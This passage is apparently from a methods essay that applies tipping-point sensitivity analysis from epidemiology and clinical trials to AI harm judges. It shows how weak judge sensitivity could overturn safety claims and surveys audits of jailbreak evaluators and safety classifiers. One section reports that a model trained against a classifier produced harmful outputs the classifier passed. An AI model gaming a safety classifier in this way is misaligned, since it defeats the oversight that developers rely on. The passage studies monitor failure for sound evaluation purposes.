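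A study can be more convincing even if a much smaller hidden bias would overturn it. Zhang and Small describe a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. Persistent low mood was reported by 31% of the bereaved and 10% of the matched controls, and the lower end of the interval for the difference was six percentage points. A hidden difference of six points would therefore overturn the result, but the study included only crashes for which the family's driver was not responsible. Being hit by someone else is close to random, so there is little reason to expect that the bereaved were already more prone to depression.

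### When the exposure affects the measurement

The closest analogue to a judge's tipping point is VanderWeele and Li's bound on differential measurement error, because a judge that is more lenient towards one model distorts the measurement of outcomes, whereas a hidden confounder distorts a comparison of the true outcomes. Here, the exposure is which model wrote the output, the true outcome is whether the output is harmful, and the measurement is whether the judge flags it.

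Their bound also applies to the smoking data. Doctors might have diagnosed lung cancer more readily in patients they knew to be smokers. For this to account for the whole ninefold ratio, they would have had to detect lung cancer at least nine times as reliably in smokers as in nonsmokers or, among people without the disease, wrongly diagnose smokers at least nine times as often as nonsmokers. The first would require missing at least 89% of lung cancers in nonsmokers, because sensitivity in smokers cannot exceed 100%. The second would not require high error rates, because false diagnoses in nine of every 10,000 healthy smokers and one of every 10,000 healthy nonsmokers would give a ratio of nine.

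A bound of this kind can also give a minimum size for the true effect. VanderWeele and Li show that the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by the largest ratio of error rates. In the earlier example, model B's flag rate is 1.5 times model A's. If neither the judge's sensitivity nor its false positive rate is more than 1.2 times as high on B as on A, then B's true rate of harm is at least 1.25 times A's.

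When people report their own exposure, the outcome can distort the report. In the Peruvian study of social support and depression, women described the support they had received at the same time as they answered questions about their mood. If depression changed the odds of reporting low support by a factor of 1.37, that could reduce the odds ratio from 1.51 to 1.1. (This rests on a further condition about how depression affects correct and incorrect answers.)

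VanderWeele and Li point out that differential measurement error can explain an association more easily than confounding can. For a risk ratio of 1.1, the E-value for confounding is 1.43, but a 1.1-fold difference in error rates may be enough to explain the association. For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 2.37, but a 1.5-fold difference may be enough. A confounder has to be related to both the exposure and the outcome, and the bias it causes is weaker than either relationship, while measurement error affects the result directly. They think researchers are still partly justified in worrying more about confounding, because some outcomes, such as death, are hard to mismeasure. Judgments about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful are much more prone to error.

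### Breakdown and falsification frontiers

Cornfield's threshold, the E-value curve and the tipping line are all found by starting from a conclusion and working back to the assumptions it needs. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) generalizes this approach. The analyst chooses a conclusion and a set of baseline assumptions, then gradually relaxes the assumptions. Its breakdown frontier is the boundary of the robust region, the set of relaxations under which the data still establish the conclusion. This region shrinks as the conclusion gets stronger.

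One application of the method used data on child soldiers in northern Uganda to estimate, among other things, the share of people who would earn more if they had been soldiers than if they had not. The baseline assumptions were that chance decided who became a soldier and that each person would have the same rank in the wage distribution either way. Weak claims still held when both assumptions failed together, while some stronger claims were much less sensitive to a failure of the second assumption than of the first.

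With a perfect judge as the baseline, the tipping line is a frontier of this kind, but its axes have a different meaning. Masten and Poirier's axes measure how far an assumption is allowed to fail, so moving outward only adds possibilities. Each point on the judge plot is an exact pair of error rates, and lowering specificity from 100% to 99.8% makes a "below the limit" conclusion safer. If we instead assume that specificity is *at least* 99.8%, it could still be 100%, so the frontier becomes a horizontal line at a sensitivity of p/τ. A developer would report this line as the cautious summary.

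Sometimes the data contradict the baseline assumptions. In *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, Masten and Poirier (2020) define the falsification frontier as the smallest relaxations of those assumptions that the data do not contradict. In the earlier tweet-classification example, the validation sample gave a false positive rate of 52.9%, but the judge flagged only 44.7% of the labels. If the judge is better than chance, the smallest relaxation is to lower the false positive rate to 44.7%, which would imply that the classifier made no errors. Its true error rate was 41%. Masten and Poirier stress that assumptions that fit the data may still be false.

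When two assumptions conflict with the data, the falsification frontier does not identify which one is wrong. The rule-based judge and the ChatGPT judge ranked Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. The frontier would show the smallest differences in the judges' error rates between the two models that could explain this disagreement. At some points on the frontier, the rule-based judge's errors would explain it, and at others the ChatGPT judge's errors would.

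A conclusion's breakdown frontier cannot lie inside the falsification frontier. The assumptions between the two are weak enough to fit the data and strong enough to support the conclusion. On the judge plot, they occupy the unshaded area on the safe side of the tipping line.

### From limits on accuracy to limits on prevalence

An analyst can also run the calculation forwards, from what is known about a judge to a range for the harm rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, assume only that sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b. The true rate must then satisfy

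(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with the range cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because the judge flags at least a share a of the harmful outputs, so p is at least aθ. The lower limit comes from supposing that the judge catches every harmful output and raises as many false alarms as b allows. With a flag rate and minimum accuracies alone, no narrower range is possible.

If the judge that flagged 60 of 10,000 outputs has a sensitivity of at least 0.80 and a specificity of at least 99.8%, the harm rate is between 0.40% and 0.75%. The upper limit reaches 1% when the minimum sensitivity falls to 0.60, the tipping sensitivity. Apart from sampling error, a range and a tipping point therefore contain the same information.

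Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts considered 65% toxic. GPT-4, now an old model, labelled 56.2% toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. Treating these rates as exact in the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the experts' 65%. Treating them as minimums gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%, and using their lower confidence limits instead widens it to 46.8% to 74.4%. To conclude from the bounds that most of the responses were toxic, which is true, a reader would need a minimum specificity of 87.6%, half a point above the measured value.

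Two weaker judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, had labelled the same responses, but their labels did not narrow the range because GPT-4's accuracy determined both ends. When Chen and colleagues kept only the number of judges that flagged each response, not which ones, the range became nearly twice as wide, running from 34.8% to 73.1%.

They also proved that some reasonable assumptions don't narrow the range of possible toxicity rates. Assuming that a judge is at least as likely to flag toxic responses as harmless ones leaves every rate from 0 to 100% possible, because the assumption allows a judge that flags both at the same rate. Narrowing the range requires a numerical assumption about the judge's accuracy, which someone has to justify.

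### How far the analogy goes

| Smoking and lung cancer | AI judge |
|---|---|
| Observed risk ratio | Flag rate, or the ratio of two models' flag rates |
| True effect of smoking | True harm rate, or the ratio of two models' harm rates |
| How lopsided the hidden factor is, and how much it raises the risk | Sensitivity and specificity, or how much they differ between models |
| Hidden factor at least nine times as common among smokers | Sensitivity at or below p/τ |
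| Strength of a recorded variable, such as gender | Error rates measured on a validation set |
| Breakdown frontier | Tipping line |

The match is weakest in the fifth row. Gender is a different variable from whatever the Darfur study failed to record, so its strength is only a guide to what a hidden variable might do. A validation set, however, measures the judge's own errors, and a developer who doubts the result can pay for more human labels. Epidemiologists in 1959 had no way to measure the gene Fisher proposed.

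This advantage is sometimes smaller than it looks. Investigators can occasionally go back and check a suspected confounder, as the cancer specialist did with vitamin C, and human labels measure the judge only on harms that people recognize and that appear in the sample. A judge might miss nearly all instances of a harm that never came up in validation, and more labels of the same kind would not reveal this.

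Error rates also have natural limits. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, so a tipping sensitivity of 0.60 is easy to interpret as a judge that misses four in ten harmful outputs. An E-value has no upper limit, and 17.5 means little until someone compares it with the strength of real risk factors. The limits help much less with false positives, because conclusions about rare harms can depend on whether the false positive rate is 0.1% or 1%, both of which are close to zero and neither of which is obviously implausible.

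Judges have the further advantage that their flag rate, sensitivity and specificity together determine the harm rate exactly, so every point on the tipping line overturns the conclusion. The E-value gives the strength at which a confounder could overturn a result, but whether it does depends on how common the confounder is. VanderWeele and Li's bound for two models is like the E-value in this respect, because it also reduces several unknowns to one number.

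### Objections to the E-value

The E-value spread quickly. By the end of 2018, researchers had reported 516 E-values in at least 87 papers, few of which concluded that confounding threatened their results. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* warns that automatic calculation may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. Defenders reply that many researchers weren't thinking about it before. Of 69 comparable papers without E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

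The same objection applies to judges. A developer could divide a flag rate by a limit in seconds and print the result beside every safety score without ever examining the judge. The defence is weaker here because a developer can usually measure the judge's error rate, and so has less excuse for reporting only that ratio.

Critics also complain that the E-value is only the risk ratio in another form. It contains no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are. VanderWeele and Ding accept that it needs context. They would trust a study with an E-value of 2.5 more if it adjusted for income, occupation, wealth and education than if it adjusted only for whether people went to college. They see an advantage in letting readers judge how plausible a confounder is, since an analyst who chooses the strength of the confounder can choose one that makes the result look robust.

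The tipping sensitivity p/τ has the same gap, because it depends only on the flag rate and the limit. A judge that catches 95% of harmful outputs and one that catches 30% can produce the same flag rate, and therefore the same tipping point, even though the safety conclusion may hold only for the first. The remedy is to report the tipping point with any available evidence about the judge, including how similar the validation outputs were to those being evaluated.

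A related complaint is that nobody has said what counts as a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding call the evidence that breastfeeding prevents infant deaths from respiratory infection reasonably strong, with an E-value of 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the end of the confidence interval. For childhood leukaemia the figures are 1.8 and 1.4, and they think a confounder of strength 1.4 is quite plausible. They made these judgments for particular diseases, whereas a universal cut-off would have accepted the vitamin C finding.

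A judge's sensitivity has a fixed scale, so a value of 0.60 is easy to interpret: the judge catches 60% of harmful responses. Whether a judge could be that poor depends on the harm. A judge that easily catches slurs may miss most of the dangerous advice written in polite technical language, so the same tipping point may be implausible for slurs but quite plausible for dangerous advice.

Several modest confounders may also add up to a strong one. Ding and VanderWeele's formula allows for this, but a reader who considers confounders one at a time may dismiss each and overlook their combined effect. Sensitivity measured on a validation set counts every missed harm, whatever the cause, so it includes the combined effect of the judge's weaknesses. Without a validation set, a reader can make the same mistake by asking whether any single weakness would make the judge miss 40% of harms, when four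 weaknesses might each account for 10%.

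## Clinical trials with missing or misclassified outcomes

Assigning treatment at random guards a trial against hidden confounders, but patients still drop out or get misdiagnosed, and either can lead to a wrong conclusion. Tipping-point analysis got its name from the dropout problem. The analyst starts with the usual assumption about the missing patients, makes it steadily less favourable to the treatment, and notes where the result tips from significant to not significant. Yan and colleagues were using the method in medical device trials by 2009.

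### Twenty missing patients in each arm

In a hypothetical trial of 400 patients, half take a new drug and half take a placebo. The outcome is whether each patient relapses within a year.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Relapsed | 36 | 60 |
| Did not relapse | 144 | 120 |
| Dropped out, outcome unknown | 20 | 20 |

Among patients with a known outcome, 20% relapsed on the drug and 33% on the placebo, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. Between 0 and 20 of the missing patients in each arm may have relapsed, which gives 21 × 21, or 441, possible combinations. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes for each combination and repeats the significance test at the 5% level.

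| Relapses among the 20 missing placebo patients | Relapses among the 20 missing drug patients at which significance is lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 14 | 20 |
| 15 or more | none is high enough |

If the missing placebo patients relapsed about as often as the other placebo patients, seven of them relapsed. The result then tips if 14 of the 20 missing drug patients (70%) relapsed. Patients who quit the drug because of side effects might well do no better than patients on the placebo, but then only about seven of the 20 would have relapsed.

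In the worst case for the drug, all 20 of its missing patients relapsed and none of the missing placebo patients did. There would then be 56 relapses on the drug and 60 on placebo, so the missing outcomes could make the result non-significant but couldn't make the drug look worse than placebo. An analyst therefore has to say which conclusion would be overturned. In *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, reclassifying 14 reports made a simple test lose significance, but it took 35 to make the two groups' proportions equal.

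When the outcome is a score, the analyst shifts the missing patients' assumed average by δ, which moves the whole arm's average by δ times the share of patients missing. Slides from the MRC Biostatistics Unit illustrate this with a trial of adherence therapy for people with schizophrenia. Quality of life averaged 40.2 with the therapy and 41.3 without it, and outcomes were missing for 14% and 6% of patients. To erase the 1.1-point deficit, the missing therapy patients would have to score about 8 points higher than those observed. To make the therapy look significantly better, they would have to score roughly 25 points, or two standard deviations, higher. If the missing patients in both arms shift together, the two shifts partly cancel, and erasing the deficit takes about 14 points.

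### Liublinska and Rubin's displays

Statisticians used graphs to examine the effect of missing outcomes before the term "tipping-point analysis" became common. Hollis (2002), in *A graphical sensitivity analysis for clinical trials with non-ignorable missing binary outcome*, proposed a graph for trials that aim to analyse every randomized patient. Liublinska and Rubin (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis for a partially missing binary outcome in a two-arm randomized clinical trial*, developed a display of every possible combination of missing outcomes in the two arms.

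For the invented trial, the horizontal axis would show the number of relapses among the missing drug patients, from 0 to 20, and the vertical axis would show the same for the missing placebo patients. Each of the 441 squares would represent one possible combination of these counts. Its shading would show the resulting p-value or estimated treatment effect, and a stepped line would separate the significant results from the rest.

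Liublinska and Rubin then add marks to show which squares are plausible. Lines can show the relapse rates observed in each arm or in earlier studies. Outlines can enclose the squares produced by different imputation models, which predict each missing outcome from what is known about the patient. The validation estimate serves the same purpose on a judge's tipping plot.

The display is easy to misread without them. The result loses significance in 110 of the 441 squares, but the squares aren't equally likely, so the chance of it being overturned isn't one in four. If the missing patients in each arm had the same risk of relapse as the observed patients in that arm, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. If the missing drug patients had a 50% risk instead, it would be about 15%.

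### What regulators ask for

The main international guideline is ICH E9(R1), which regulators and drug companies wrote together. The American edition, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), lists tipping-point analysis as one way to describe how far an assumption must fail before the interpretation changes. Under the guidance, companies should plan such analyses in advance for every estimate that will matter to a regulatory decision. The trial report should state whether each analysis was planned, added while the trial was still blinded, or done afterwards. The guidance isn't binding and sets no threshold for calling a result robust.

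Regulators have also recommended varying the assumptions about the two arms separately, according to the American Statistical Association's *Strategies to Assess the Impact of Informative Missingness in Regulatory Submissions* (2026). In the invented trial, the drug's advantage stays significant whenever an analyst assumes the same number of relapses among the missing patients in both arms, for every number from 0 to 20. The analyst can find the tipping points only by assuming different numbers for the two arms.

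The method also appears in published FDA reviews, and a talk hosted by PSI (2022), a society of pharmaceutical statisticians, went through six of these. In 2012, FDA reviewers ran tipping-point analyses on a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The benefit stopped being significant when they assumed that patients who left the trial differed from those who stayed. An FDA advisory committee voted 6 to 4 against approval, with one abstention (Husten, 2012, *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Against ACS Indication for Rivaroxaban*).

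The company then tried to trace the missing patients. According to NEJM (2013), it established whether 843 of 1,338 participants were alive and said that the reduction in deaths held up. Citeline's *Recapturing Missing Vital Status Not Enough To Rescue Xarelto ACS Claim* reports that committee members thought the new data added little on the main outcome and slightly weakened the result on deaths. Yet statisticians who later ran their own tipping-point analyses on the trial judged its findings robust. Both sides used the same method on the same trial, so they probably disagreed about how much the missing patients could have differed from the others.

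*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the lung cancer trial CodeBreaK 200, 13% of patients in the control arm never took the standard drug, docetaxel, compared with 1.2% of those assigned to the new drug, sotorasib. Patients knew which drug they would get, and most of the untreated docetaxel patients withdrew within five weeks. If the patients who withdrew were healthier than those who stayed, the trial made docetaxel look worse than it was. An FDA committee voted 10 to 2 against sotorasib, mainly because of the uneven dropout.

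In trials like this one, which measure the time until a patient gets worse or dies, the analyst can multiply missing patients' risk after they leave by a factor. A factor above 1 for the new drug, or below 1 for the control, makes the assumption less favorable to the new drug. Simpler methods assume, for example, that a chosen number of the patients who left the new drug got worse on the day they left. Oodally and colleagues say that regulators often ask for such methods but that they are not guaranteed to give sensible results. The tipping points from the two approaches are also hard to compare, because one is a risk multiplier and the other is a number of patients.

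According to the American Statistical Association's account, these trials still lack a consistent framework. Companies and the FDA often disagree about which scenarios are relevant and where the analysis should start.

### Warning accuracy and a prostate cancer trial

A patient who completes the trial can still get the wrong diagnosis. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) calculates the smallest number of wrong diagnoses that could overturn a trial's result. It also converts this number into the warning accuracy, the highest share of correct diagnoses at which the result could still be overturned. A result with a lower warning accuracy can withstand a larger share of wrong diagnoses.

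A small p-value doesn't guarantee that a result can withstand misclassified outcomes. In one example, the only treated patient has the outcome and none of 1,000 untreated patients do. The p-value is below 0.001, but if the treated patient's diagnosis were wrong, no evidence of an effect would remain.

They applied the method to the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which gave men aged 55 or older either finasteride or a placebo for seven years. Finasteride appeared to prevent prostate cancer but promote its more aggressive, high-grade form.

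| | Any prostate cancer | High-grade cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed on finasteride | 803 of 4,368 (18.4%) | 280 of 4,358 (6.4%) |
| Diagnosed on placebo | 1,147 of 4,692 (24.4%) | 237 of 4,679 (5.1%) |
| p-value | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.007 |
| Fewest wrong diagnoses that overturn the result | 147 | 11 |
| Warning accuracy | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Missed cancers among them | 132 on finasteride | 9 on placebo |
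| False diagnoses among them | 15 on placebo | 2 on finasteride |

Heng and Shaw calculate these numbers with an integer program, a method for finding the best whole-number solution to a problem with constraints. The program treats the men's true outcomes as unknowns and searches for the fewest changes to the recorded diagnoses that would change whether the test result is statistically significant.

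Heng and Shaw use four unknowns for each of the 221 clinics, rather than one for each of about 9,000 men. Each unknown is the number of true cancers in one group, such as men on placebo whom doctors recorded as cancer-free. This keeps the solver from searching through solutions that differ only by swapping two men with the same clinic, treatment and diagnosis. For trials made up of many small sets of patients, such as matched pairs, the program counts how many sets follow each possible pattern. In simulated trials with about 10,000 patients, the average solving time was under nine seconds on a laptop.

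The men whose diagnoses the solver changes form a sensitive set. Several sets may be equally small, but they generally contain the same mix of errors. Heng and Shaw call each error type's share of this mix its sensitivity weight. For the high-grade result, missed cancers in the placebo arm have 82% of the weight and false diagnoses in the finasteride arm have 18%. When diagnoses are rechecked, the errors with the most weight are the ones to check for first.

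The weights also help readers judge whether the errors that would overturn a result are likely. Finasteride shrinks the prostate, which makes a biopsy more likely to find an existing cancer, so doctors probably missed more cancers in the placebo arm. Those errors would explain away the high-grade result. Overturning the prevention result would require the opposite pattern, with many missed cancers on finasteride. Heng and Shaw conclude that the prevention result is more reliable and that the high-grade result is more likely to come from misdiagnosis.

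### Eleven errors in the worst places, or hundreds spread evenly

The figure of 11 assumes the worst case for individual diagnoses. A tipping point stated as average error rates, as it is for AI judges, gives a very different impression of the same 280 and 237 high-grade cancers.

If biopsies missed 30% of high-grade cancers in each arm and made no false diagnoses, the true counts would be about 400 cases on finasteride and 339 on placebo. The 222 missed cases would be 20 times the 11 wrong diagnoses that could overturn the result, and accuracy would be 97.5%, well below the warning accuracy. The conclusion would still stand, because the true gap between the arms would be wider than the recorded one.

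To overturn the result, biopsies would have to be worse in the placebo arm. If biopsies found every high-grade cancer in the finasteride arm and made no false diagnoses, the true rates in the two arms would be equal when biopsies caught 79% of the high-grade cancers in the placebo arm and missed 64. The result would stop being statistically significant with only 19 missed cancers, when biopsies caught about 93%.

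Nineteen is still more than 11, because a test on the totals ignores the clinics. Heng and Shaw used the Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the number of cancers on finasteride at each clinic with the number expected from the share of men there who took it. If 80% of a clinic's men took finasteride, one more cancer in its placebo arm raises the expected number by 0.8. If only 20% did, it raises it by 0.2. The solver can put all the errors at the clinics where they do the most damage, as a malicious judge might. (The directed label flips on models A and B had no clinics to choose between, so simple counting was enough.)

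The worst case requires no assumptions about how errors arise. If doctors made fewer than 11 mistakes, the high-grade result holds, wherever the mistakes were. But in a trial of 9,000 men, hardly anyone could promise so few mistakes. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare outcome, since a doctor who declared every man free of high-grade cancer would agree with 94% of the recorded diagnoses. Average error rates are easier to compare with a validation study, so they are usually more useful for judging whether errors could plausibly overturn the result. The sensitive set is more useful for deciding which diagnoses to recheck.

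### Who decides what is plausible

Neither kind of tipping point shows how likely it is that the errors are that bad. Analysts who want to keep the result can see which assumptions would overturn it and then call them implausible, and nothing in the method prevents this.

The definition of the tipping point sometimes includes this judgment. *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, which reports a trial of an app for people with mild cognitive impairment, defines the tipping point as the shift at which either the effect loses significance or the shift becomes "clinically implausible". The search can therefore end because the analysts find the shift implausible, while the effect is still significant. A reader given only the number couldn't tell which condition ended the search.

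A tipping point can be judged by comparing it with something measured. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* does this in a simulated example where some patients don't return their questionnaires. The treatment effect disappears if the missing treated patients were 7.2 points worse than predicted. Recorded differences between patients who returned questionnaires and those who didn't were equivalent to 4 to 6 points, so the paper places 7.2 at the boundary of plausibility. That is fair for the point where the effect disappears, but the effect loses statistical significance at 4.7 points, which is within the measured range.

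Experts can also supply the range if they can picture the quantity. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure in practice* calibrates its assumptions about missing IQ scores before drawing a tipping-point plot for the association between gender and IQ at age 15. Varying the assumed shift in missing scores at age 8 barely changed the association, but assuming that missing scores at 15 were 5 units lower almost halved it, so an expert's time is best spent on the scores at 15.

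The most direct reply is to fix the plausible region before anyone sees the results. ICH E9(R1) partly does this by asking companies to specify the analysis in advance. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two trials, evoke and evoke+, whose sensitivity analyses included tipping-point analyses that varied the assumptions for both arms. But a plan can list the assumptions to test without specifying which would count against the drug.

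In the invented relapse trial, the team might commit to a region in which the missing drug patients relapse at up to twice the observed rate and the missing placebo patients at no less than half of theirs. The harshest case is then about eight relapses among the missing drug patients and three among the missing placebo patients. The result holds, because with three placebo relapses it would take ten on the drug to overturn it. If the region instead allowed three times the drug rate and a third of the placebo rate, the harshest case would be about 12 and two. That would overturn the result, since with two placebo relapses the tipping point is nine on the drug. Both regions sound reasonable, but a team that chose between them after seeing the display would know which one preserved the result.

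Committing to a region in advance prevents that choice, but a company can still commit to one that is too generous. This is why the guideline treats the plan as something to agree with the regulator.

An AI developer can make the same commitment before running the judge. In the earlier example with 60 flags in 10,000 outputs and a 1% limit, the tipping sensitivity was 0.60, or about 0.73 after allowing for sampling error. If the developer had committed to 0.70 as the lowest believable sensitivity, the safety claim would hold using the first figure but not the second. To make the commitment binding, the developer would also have to state in advance which figure counts.

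## Whether the error rates at the tipping point are plausible: evidence on harm judges

In the example with 60 flags in 10,000 outputs and a limit of 1%, the safety claim fails if the judge catches 60% or fewer of the harmful outputs, or about 74% or fewer after allowing for sampling error. Published audits show that only some AI judges do better than that, and that the same judge can be above or below the threshold depending on the text it evaluates.

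### Sensitivities that researchers have measured

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated ways of deciding whether an adversarial prompt had worked. One of the two test sets had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, and human labels counted 73 as successful attacks. Five of the six methods ran on the same underlying model and differed only in procedure. JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, caught about 67 of the 73. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, caught about 55. (These counts follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that Mu reports.)

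An older judge, GPT-4, did about as well in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). Three experts labeled 100 responses by majority vote, and GPT-4's error rates against those labels imply that it caught 33 of 38 harmful responses.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) studied medical answers that give a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough information. Afrasyab selected 72 answers without looking at any judge's labels, and three physicians rated them. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged all six answers that at least two physicians considered unsafe.

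The lowest figures come from *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven safety classifiers on 35,508 responses to disguised harmful prompts in Chinese. Only YuFeng-XGuard clearly exceeded 60%, and WildGuard caught the fewest harmful responses.

| Judge | Harmful outputs caught | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, medical answers | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 45% |
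| JADES | 67 of 73 | 0.92 | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 33 of 38 | 0.87 | 5% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 of 73 | 0.75 | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, disguised prompts | about 4,500 of 7,040 | 0.64 | 12% |
| WildGuard, disguised prompts | 23% | 0.23 | 3% |

The false positive rates in the last column are a reason not to assume these sensitivities for a judge that flagged only 60 of 10,000 outputs. Its false positive rate on those outputs can't be much above 0.6%, while every judge in the table had a rate of 3% or more. The difference is partly because the harmless responses in these tests are hard cases, while most outputs in a routine evaluation are obviously harmless. But a judge may also flag rarely because its threshold for flagging is high, and such a judge will miss more harmful outputs. WildGuard had the lowest false positive rate of the seven classifiers and also the lowest sensitivity. Qwen3Guard, another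 of the seven, can give an intermediate verdict. When Yang and colleagues counted that verdict as safe, Qwen3Guard caught 45% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. When they counted it as unsafe, Qwen3Guard caught 60% and wrongly flagged 15%.

High sensitivity is also easy to get if false alarms don't matter. On the 100 responses used to check GPT-4, a keyword matcher missed the same share of harmful responses as GPT-4 but wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

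Many papers report only how often a judge and a human agree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gives 95% to 96% agreement for Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 examples, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) gives a kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 185 responses. Neither number is comparable to a tipping sensitivity. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that flags nothing agrees with a perfect human 99% of the time.

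### Audits that start from another judge's verdicts

The most alarming headline result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which four widely used judges were often close to 50% accurate. The paper's dataset contains 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. People considered 1,437 responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), though the paper's text swaps the percentages. The accuracy figures come from a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each model and attack. On a balanced sample, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 54% means a J of 0.08.

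Those figures don't measure how well the judges would do on ordinary outputs, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Every harmless response in the sample was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, which makes the other judges' specificity look worse than it would on a normal mix. The sample also excludes harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so if judges tend to miss the same responses, the other judges' sensitivity looks better than it is.

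The audit shows that many flags on adversarial outputs are false, which makes a claim that the harm rate is below a limit harder to overturn. If only 22% of the 60 flags were correct, the judge would have found 13 harmful outputs, and the model would reach the 1% limit only if the judge had missed another 87. The tipping sensitivity would fall from 0.60 to 0.13. However, false flags weaken a claim that a model exceeds a limit, or a ranking of attacks by success rate.

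In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked instead at responses that a judge had passed. They trained a Llama model using Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Two annotators then read 200 responses from the end of training. Ten of the responses that Jev had passed with at least 93% confidence were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged one of the ten.

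A sensitivity of 0.10 would overturn almost any safety claim, but Jev had missed all ten of these responses, and they came from a model trained to satisfy Jev. They may also be borderline, since the two annotators never both labelled the same response harmful. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, caught seven of the nine harmful responses on which Jev was unsure.

More generally, different judges often miss the same harmful responses. On a public set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, made by a different company, missed 15 of those 30. Lee and colleagues calculate that it would have missed about three if the two judges' errors were independent. So a second judge's failure to find harmful responses is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

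### Testing the judge on known harmful outputs

A developer can test a tipping sensitivity directly by giving the judge outputs that people have already found harmful, then comparing the tipping value with the lower confidence bound on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches k of n outputs, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the sensitivity at which it would catch k or more only 5% of the time. With no misses, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), so catching 20 of 20 gives 0.86. Catching 9 of 10 gives about 0.61, just enough to rule out a sensitivity of 0.60.

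| Known harmful outputs | Most misses that still exclude 0.60 | Most misses that still exclude 0.74 | Chance that a judge with sensitivity 0.80 excludes 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 41% |
| 50 | 13 | 7 | 89% |

So ten outputs can be enough, but a fairly good judge will usually fail such a small test. Fifty give it a reasonable chance.

By this standard, GPT-5.4-nano's six out of six gives a bound of 0.607, which is high enough to dismiss the tipping point. Under a slightly stricter definition, which counts an answer as unsafe if any one of the physicians thought so, the judge caught seven of eight, and the bound drops to 0.53, which is too low to dismiss it.

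Harmful outputs are hard to collect by random sampling. At a harm rate of 1%, a developer who labels 1,000 random outputs will find about ten harmful ones, and the judge has to catch at least nine of them. Finding 50 would take about 5,000 labels. Labelling only the flagged outputs takes fewer labels but can't measure sensitivity, because it finds none of the harmful outputs the judge missed.

As a reasonable compromise, Afrasyab chose answers to the kinds of prompts most likely to produce unsafe ones. This raised the share of unsafe answers to 9% without favouring answers the judge would catch. But the estimate applies to the harms those prompts produce, which may be easier to spot than others.

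### Auditing the outputs that the judge passed

The developer can also check for missed harms directly, without estimating the judge's sensitivity. If at least 1% of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, there are at least 100 harmful outputs. The judge flagged only 60 outputs, so at least 40 harmful ones are among the 9,940 it passed, a share of at least 0.40%. If people read a random sample of n passed outputs, the chance of finding no harmful ones is at most about (1 − 0.0040)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 750. If a sample of that size contains no harmful outputs, the developer can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more in this batch with 95% confidence.

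Reading the 60 flags first makes the audit smaller, because each false alarm means the judge must have missed more harm among the unflagged items for the claim to fail.

| Flags that people confirm as harmful | Tipping sensitivity | Missed harms needed to reach 1% | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 40 | about 750 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 60 | about 500 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 80 | about 370 |
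| 0 | 0 | 100 | about 300 |

Sixty labels could therefore cut the tipping sensitivity by two thirds. Collecting them takes little work, so it makes sense for a developer to do this first.

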